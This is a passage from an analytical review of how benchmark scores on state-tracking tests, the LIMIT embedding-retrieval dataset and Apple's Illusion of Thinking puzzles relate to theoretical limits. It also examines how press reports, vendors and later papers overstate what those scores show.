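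The last group (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) had to write out the final state. These models did well on the r-trivial and aperiodic tiers, but on the soluble and general tiers their accuracy fell to chance when inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Petty and colleagues call them reasoning models but don't report how much reasoning they allowed, what output limit they set or whether the models could run code. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the theorem applies to these scores.

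### Output limits and code

Lee reran parts of StateBench with known settings. The main runs had a limit of 16,384 output tokens, and each cell covered 30 items. Some runs had a limit of 65,536 tokens and used high reasoning effort.

| Model, tier and input length | Correct | Stopped by the limit | Correct with the higher limit | Correct with a code tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, soluble, 32,000 tokens | 17 | 13 | not tested | 30 |
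| Opus 5.5, general, 32,000 tokens | 4 | 24 | not tested | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol, soluble, 32,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol, general, 32,000 tokens | 0 | 4 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna, soluble, 16,000 tokens | 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna, general, 16,000 tokens | 2 | 0 | 2 | 24 |

Opus correctly answered all 17 of the soluble items it finished, so its score of 17 out of 30 reflects the output limit. Critics raised a similar objection to the puzzle tests in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Sol and Luna usually finished and were still wrong, even with four times the output. The TC0 limit can't explain this, because both models could write intermediate steps and did just as badly on the soluble tier. All three models solved most or all of the items when they could use code, which confirms that the questions are clear and the answer key is sound.

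A designer can estimate how much output a test requires. Sonnet used about 28 tokens per swap on the room documents, so at that rate a limit of 16,384 tokens is enough for roughly 590 updates. StateBench's longest sequences would need about 1.8 million tokens at the same rate. A model without a code tool could fail on those simply because it reaches its output limit.

### How realistic the updates are

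Petty and colleagues use CruxEval, a set of short Python functions, to support the benchmark's relevance. They measured sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a variable could alter the final output. The median was 0.08 for r-trivial and aperiodic sequences, 0.76 for soluble ones and 0.75 for general ones. Sensitivity was very high for many CruxEval functions and very low for many others.

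This suggests that real code often requires more than aperiodic tracking. But soluble and general sequences have almost the same sensitivity, so the measure can't show that code requires S5-style tracking. Petty and colleagues leave open how often such tracking arises in natural data.

The fixed wording also makes the updates easy for ordinary software to handle. Lee solved all 15 room documents with a text-matching rule and a short program, which took about a quarter of a millisecond for 1,000 swaps. In real records, reading an update may be harder than applying it. On 500 free-form comments from Apache software projects, a model that Lee adapted to the task identified the recorded change 68.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for guesses based on how common each value was.

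### Olmo Hybrid as a test of the theory's practical value

Merrill and colleagues approached realism differently, by building a model designed to escape both limits and checking whether it did better on ordinary text. The model, Olmo Hybrid, replaces three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3 with GDN layers that allow negative eigenvalues. In theory, the GDN layers track changes and the remaining attention layers look things up.

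A small experiment tested the two abilities together. Each program made a series of swaps among five pointers into a list of bits, and the model then had to give the bit at one of them. The hybrid stayed essentially perfect at every size tested, up to 128 swaps and 128 bits, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model got worse. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve this task at any length and that a purely recurrent model cannot. They prove that a transformer cannot either, assuming TC0 and NC1 differ.

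At full scale, they trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. It matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, and matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer. The table compares the models' benchmark scores after pretraining and after mid-training, a later stage on selected data.

| Subject | Olmo 3, pretraining | Hybrid, pretraining | Olmo 3, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
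|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The hybrid was ahead in every subject after mid-training, although it also used a larger batch size and slightly different data at that stage. Code gained the least, even though running code was the main example of what the new architecture should make possible.

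The hybrid also did better on long inputs. On RULER at 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Part of that difference comes from a new method of extending the model to long inputs. When both models used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9. Results were mixed after further training for chat and reasoning: the hybrid scored 73.6 on MMLU against 69.1 for Olmo 3, but 10.2 against 20.4 on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the training data, which they had developed for Olmo 3, suited the hybrid less well.

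They explain the faster pretraining with a model in which language consists of many separate small tasks, some common and some rare. A task that an architecture can express takes *T* relevant examples to learn. One that it can't express takes a larger number, *T*′, because the model has to approximate it case by case. If a share ε of the tasks is inexpressible, and the model eventually learns both kinds equally well, the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data is proportional to

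(1 − ε) *T*^s + ε *T*′^s,

where the exponent *s* depends on how quickly tasks become rarer. An architecture with a smaller ε then needs less data for the same loss, even on benchmarks that seem unrelated to state tracking.

Experiments with models of up to a billion parameters are consistent with this account. Merrill and colleagues modeled the loss as *E* + *A*/*N*^0.22 + *B*/*D*^0.22, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The fitted value of *B* was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a difference larger than the statistical uncertainty. All else being equal, the hybrid needs about 43% fewer tokens than the transformer to reduce the last term to the same value.

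But another of their experiments casts doubt on the role of state tracking. The table shows the billion-parameter models' average error, in bits per byte, on mathematics, code and question-answering tasks.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with GDN, negative eigenvalues | 0.669 |
| Hybrid with GDN, no negative eigenvalues | 0.667 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 0.698 |

The Mamba-2 result fits the theory, because Mamba designs are limited to TC0. But removing negative eigenvalues from GDN made no clear difference here, even though it cut the hybrid's accuracy at 128 updates from near perfect to 36% in the small state-tracking experiment. The ability to track swaps therefore doesn't seem to explain the improvement in ordinary benchmark scores. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory, and suggest that GDN may have some other benefit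 or may be more expressive than transformers even without negative eigenvalues. The pretrained hybrid also scored at chance on StateBench's general tier, which is further evidence that better state tracking doesn't explain its other gains.

### Comparison with retrieval

The choice of task is better supported here than in LIMIT. Weller and colleagues had to guess which relevance matrix would be hardest, whereas Barrington's theorem identifies S5 as one of the hardest problems in its class. The theorem and the benchmark also define success the same way, as an exact final state, with no margin left out of the score. The class of models is also less sensitive to technical details than it once seemed. Svete and colleagues prove that for transformers with filler tokens and enough numerical precision, attention type and model width don't change which problems the transformers can solve.

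StateBench also has stronger controls than LIMIT. LIMIT's sparser versions changed the documents along with the relevance matrix, but StateBench's tiers keep the variables and the positions of the updates fixed. Training several architectures on the same data shows which failures also occur in architectures the theorem doesn't cover.

The link between the theorem and a score is weaker for state tracking than for LIMIT. A designer can prove that LIMIT is well within the theoretical limit for real embedding models. There is no comparable proof for state tracking with a given model and input length, and the limit rests on a conjecture. The models that people use most can also write intermediate steps or run code, so the theorem does not apply to them.

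A more direct test would vary the model's depth. Under the pairwise method, adding a fixed number of layers should double the longest sequence a transformer can track without writing out intermediate steps. If researchers trained transformers of many depths and found this pattern on the general tier but not on the soluble one, they would have much better evidence that depth is the cause. If extra layers made no difference, training would be the more likely cause.

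## What a score supports, and how it gets read as a general verdict

Most readers want to know whether to use this kind of model at all, but even a test with good controls produces only a score. Getting from the score to that decision requires several claims, each of which needs evidence beyond what supports the previous one. The table applies these claims to LIMIT, using the evidence available in late 2026.

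| Claim | Evidence it needs | Status for LIMIT |
|---|---|---|
| This model failed under this protocol | Repeat runs with the same settings | Well supported for single-vector models |
| It failed because of the named limit | Proof that the test set lies beyond the limit for this model, plus controls | False for the tested models at full size |
| Every model of its kind must fail | A theorem covering this test set and the whole class | False for LIMIT, though true of some much larger tasks |
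| Users will meet the failure | Records of what users ask, and scores on those requests | Little evidence |
| Models of this kind are unfit for the job | Errors and costs on the job itself, compared with the alternatives | Not shown |

Independent runs show the same basic failure. For example, Weller and colleagues measured a recall@2 of 0.4% for Snowflake's Arctic Embed, and Bracher and Vakulenko got about 0.5%. But a lack of dimensions can't be the cause, because five are enough for LIMIT and the tested models have at least 1,024.

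It is harder to judge whether users will meet the failure. Single-vector models do fail on some realistic searches. Wikum and colleagues measured an average recall of 14.8% for a fine-tuned DistilBERT on BRIGHT reasoning questions it hadn't seen. But nothing connects those errors to LIMIT's overlapping pairs of documents.

Some of these claims matter even if others are false. A company choosing a search engine needs to know how often its users will get bad results, whatever the cause, and what the alternatives cost. The cause matters more to someone predicting the next generation of models, because better training can fix a learnability problem but not a proven limit.

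### The paper's own wording

In their abstract, Weller and colleagues describe a theorem about embedding dimension, a dataset based on it, and the failure of leading models on that dataset. They then call for new techniques to resolve "this fundamental limitation." A reader could easily conclude that the theorem explains the scores.

The limitations section is more careful. It says that the theorem may not hold for other architectures and that nobody can tell in advance which types of combinations will fail. But it doesn't mention that LIMIT itself needs very few dimensions. That is in the results, in a paragraph that opens by saying that embedding dimension fundamentally limits single-vector models. Two sentences later, it says that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46-document version and that the models must have other weaknesses.

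### Press reports

The technology news site VentureBeat wrote that single-vector search would hit a "hard ceiling" and that neither bigger models nor more training data would solve the problem. It cited the experiment in which training on similar examples barely helped, and concluded that the models "fundamentally lack the capacity to solve the task." VentureBeat left out that, in the same experiment, the same model got nearly every test query right after training on those queries, which shows that the model had the capacity.

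Near the end of the VentureBeat article, the researchers contradict the idea of a hard ceiling. They say that single vectors are in theory "incredibly powerful – far more than current models demonstrate," and that the geometric capacity exists but nobody has yet trained models to use it fully. They are describing a problem of learnability, and Wikum and colleagues later found much the same thing by measurement.

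The researchers also told developers that a system is hitting the geometric limits if it keeps returning only one of several documents that a query needs. But that symptom doesn't establish the cause, because models miss one or both of the right documents on most LIMIT queries even though their embeddings have enough dimensions for a perfect score. Whatever the cause, the researchers recommend combining embeddings with keyword search and testing a system on queries that need specific sets of documents.

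TechTalks' *New DeepMind research reveals a fundamental limit in vector embeddings* went further and described the fine-tuning result as proof that the difficulty is intrinsic to the architecture, but one small training run can't prove that.

### Vendors and an early skeptic

Companies that sell search tools had a reason to favor the broad reading. Shaped's *The Vector Bottleneck* says that single-vector models cannot cope with complex combinations "no matter how large the dimension." But the article also quotes the theorem that a dimension equal to the sign rank is always enough. It says LIMIT was designed to have a high sign rank, although its sign rank is at most five.

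Shaped also presents an extrapolation as a guarantee. Weller and colleagues extended a curve from small experiments to larger collections. Shaped acknowledges criticism of that curve, yet writes that a 512-dimensional model is "guaranteed to fail" on some pairs beyond about 500,000 documents. The five-dimensional construction disproves this because it works for a collection of any size.

The article's everyday examples have a different problem. The geometric limit arises only across many queries, so one bad result is not evidence of it. For example, a request to compare the fiscal policies of Franklin Roosevelt and Ronald Reagan needs a good document about each, but a model may well return one shallow document that mentions both.

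ZeroEntropy's *On The Geometric Limit of Dense Single Vector Embeddings* (2025) promotes the company's reranker, a model that reads the query together with each candidate document and reorders the candidates by relevance. ZeroEntropy reranked the top 100 results from an OpenAI embedding model on the full version of LIMIT and reported that recall@20 rose from 4.35% to 83.5%.

These figures are hard to reconcile. A reranker can only reorder the documents it receives, so recall@20 after reranking can't exceed recall@100 before it. The embedding model would therefore have needed a recall@100 of at least 83.5%, even though its first 20 results contained only 4.35% of the right documents. The best single-vector model that Weller and colleagues tested had a recall@100 of 18.9%. ZeroEntropy doesn't report the embedding model's recall@100. The reranked scores would be possible on the 46-document version,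 where the first 100 results include every document, but the article describes the full version.

This also limits how much reranking can help, because even a perfect reranker would find only 18.9% of LIMIT's relevant documents in that best model's top 100.

Hongsup Shin (2025) was more skeptical in an early review for the Austin ML Journal Club, a reading group. Shin objected to the paper's "absolutist framing" and its use of queries with only two relevant documents. Shin also questioned whether optimizing free vectors shows the best possible case, because an optimizer can fail to find a solution that exists. The 2026 experiments with a different loss function supported this second objection. However, the review wrongly describes each query as a check for whether two attributes occur in the same document. The correct answer to a LIMIT query is the two people who share one attribute.

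### Citations in later research

Some researchers have repeated the broad reading too. The survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) presents the failures on LIMIT as evidence that the bound is valid. But a proof doesn't need support from test scores, and failures on a test within the limit couldn't provide any. Killingback and colleagues more cautiously write that the findings "suggest" a ceiling tied to dimension, and they give this as a reason to measure the effect of dimension themselves.

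Wikum and colleagues describe LIMIT more accurately, as a construction on which no embedding model of *sufficiently low* dimension can be perfect. Their description is true whatever the scores turn out to be, and it leads readers to ask how low the dimension has to be.

### The case for generative retrieval

Bracher and Vakulenko use LIMIT to argue for generative retrieval, in which a language model writes identifiers for the documents it retrieves instead of comparing vectors. They tested two such systems, SEAL and MINDER, without training either on LIMIT.

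In SEAL, any phrase in a document can serve as its identifier. For a query about who likes hot chocolate, the model can generate "Hot Chocolate", and an index finds the documents that contain that phrase. The index also restricts the model to phrases that occur in the collection. A phrase adds more to a document's score if the model assigns it a high probability given the query and if it is rare in the collection. In MINDER, a document's identifiers also include questions it could answer.

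On the original LIMIT, the best versions of SEAL and MINDER reached recall@2 scores of 91.7% and 95.8%, ahead of BM25 and far ahead of every single-vector model. Giving MINDER ideal questions for every document raised its score to 98.8%.

Their harder version, LIMIT-H, has one distractor for each of the 46 people who are correct answers. Each distractor names the same person and items but doesn't say the person likes them. For example, one describes Olinda Posso imagining a utopia where bagels float above rivers of hot chocolate. LIMIT-HS includes each distractor twice. The table gives average recall@2 over three versions of each test, which use the verbs "likes", "owns" and "touches". The first row gives the expected score for picking two documents at random from those that name the item.

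| System | LIMIT | LIMIT-H | LIMIT-HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among documents naming the item | 100% | 50% | 33% |
| BM25 | 85.7% | 24.9% | 20.8% |
| SEAL, original scoring | 85.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SEAL, standard beam search | 94.7% | 58.9% | 43.3% |
| MINDER, standard beam search | 95.4% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| MINDER, ideal questions | 98.6% | 65.5% | 50.9% |

With distractors present, the generative systems do only slightly better than choosing at random among documents that name the item. Bracher and Vakulenko attribute this to identifier ambiguity. The phrases that SEAL generates on LIMIT-H are almost never unique to the correct documents, so correct documents and distractors get nearly the same score. With standard beam search, which keeps only the most promising phrases, the average score gap between SEAL's first and fourth results shrinks from 61.2 to 5.0. SEAL's original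 scoring also counts phrases that the search would normally discard. On LIMIT-H, these phrases occur almost entirely in distractors, which then take both top places on all 1,000 queries.

This error analysis is more convincing than the paper's explanation of the original result. Bracher and Vakulenko attribute the failure of single-vector models to a "vector bottleneck", meaning that the embedding space lacks the capacity to separate all the pairs, but the five-dimensional solution rules that out. SEAL succeeds on LIMIT largely by finding an exact phrase, much as BM25 does, so its score isn't evidence of greater general capacity. The paper also suggests that generative retrieval may be essential for requests with several constraints, but every LIMIT query has only one.

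### A broad verdict without a theorem

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) drew similarly broad conclusions from puzzles that, unlike LIMIT, had no impossibility theorem behind them. The researchers, from Apple, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, with 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

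In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, this takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actor-agent pairs cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

Accuracy on every puzzle fell to almost zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning," and many readers took the paper as proof that such models don't really reason.

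*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that some puzzles required more output than the models could produce and that others had no solution. The output objection's strength depends on what the models had to write. The next table uses the comment's corrected estimate of 10 tokens per move. Its last column shows how often a model would get every move right if it had a 99% chance of getting each one right.

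| Disks | Moves | Tokens if the list appears once | Tokens if the model rewrites the list after every move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 4,960 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 81,280 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 326,400 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5.2 million | 0.003% |

The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. If they had rewritten the list after every move, they would have run out of tokens at about that size. But the instructions asked for a complete list only for each possible solution they explored. The comment's first version also mistakenly stated 5 tokens per move, while its formulas used 10. Assuming constant rewriting, the correction lowers the largest puzzle that fits within the token limit from seven disks to six.

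Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that the first wrong move usually comes early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Even so, they removed the tests with more than 12 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi test, giving models 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off. It concluded that token limits were not the main obstacle, which supports Shojaee and colleagues on this point.

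The critics were right that some River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable. There is no solution for six or more pairs in a three-person boat, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also identifies these cases as a serious flaw. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, explaining that larger ones need a four-person boat, which changes the puzzle's structure. With that boat, one pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time, so adding pairs makes the solution longer but hardly more difficult.

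The failure remains without those cases, because the models already failed at three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few River Crossing examples in training. If so, unfamiliar input would be a cause of the failure, and the result would support a much weaker claim than that of a fundamental barrier.

A steady rate of small slips could also produce much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. As the last column of the table shows, a model that gets 99% of moves right would usually solve five disks and almost never solve ten, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. Knowing the algorithm wouldn't prevent such slips. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token, and its performance still collapsed. That rules out random sampling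 as the main cause, but a model can make mistakes without it.

The known limit on transformers that answer immediately doesn't apply here, because these models could write at least one step per move, so the results describe the models of early 2025. The newer models that solved all of Lee's 1,000-swap room documents handled about as many steps as ten disks require, though on a different task.

The researchers excluded code tools because they wanted to study reasoning without them. This is reasonable for a test of reasoning, but it means the scores can't show whether a model with tools is fit for a job.

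### Reading too much into a pass

High scores lead to the opposite mistake of thinking the theorem has been disproved. ColBERT's perfect score on LIMIT after fine-tuning doesn't refute the theorem, which doesn't cover multi-vector models. A perfect score from a 1,024-dimensional single-vector model wouldn't refute it either, because the theorem allows a model of that size to solve the test.

A model that is certain to fail on some inputs can still pass a benchmark. Suppose a theorem guarantees that a model must fail on at least one of a million combinations. If it fails on only one, a test of 1,000 combinations drawn at random will miss it 99.9% of the time. Passing all 1,000 is good evidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3% on combinations drawn the same way, but not that it is zero.

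The copying bound for recurrent models is much easier to test. If random strings carry ten more bits than a model's memory can hold, the model can copy at most one string in 1,024. If it copies most of them, the designer must have underestimated its memory or used strings with a pattern that made them easier to store.

A good score after fine-tuning can also lead readers to dismiss a limit. When S and colleagues trained a single-vector model on queries about two items, its recall@2 on LIMIT rose from 0.8% to 28.4%. This shows that the model's original training was part of the problem, but dimension could still limit performance on other tasks.

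The five-dimensional solution is easy to overstate too. S and colleagues caution that such results apply to a fixed, known set of queries and are most useful when each query has few relevant documents. The same construction needs 2,001 dimensions when each query has 1,000 relevant documents.

Two papers from 2026 prove different but compatible results about the required dimension, because they cover different relevance matrices. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* proves that the dimension grows slowly with the size of the collection when each query has a small, fixed number of relevant documents. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* proves that it can grow exponentially with the number of conditions in a query, using matrices in which nearly every document is relevant.

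### A template for reporting a score

A short statement published next to the score would prevent most of these misreadings. It should name the model class, the limited resource, the protocol, the controls, the claim that the score supports and a tempting claim that it doesn't. For LIMIT, it could read as follows:

The test gave six single-vector embedding models from 2025 or earlier 1,000 one-item queries, each with two relevant documents in a collection of 50,000, and no training on the task. The models found fewer than one in five of the right documents in their first 100 results. Keyword search found 93.6%, so the answer key is sound. Poor generalization is a major reason for the models' failure, since a fine-tuned model that answers every training query correctly gets only 6.8% on new ones. The test doesn't show that embedding dimension makes this failure unavoidable. The models have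 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, while five are enough for this test set if document scores may be very close together, and the best possible query vectors reach 100% recall@2 with a small model's existing document vectors. The test also doesn't show that single-vector models are unfit for ordinary search.
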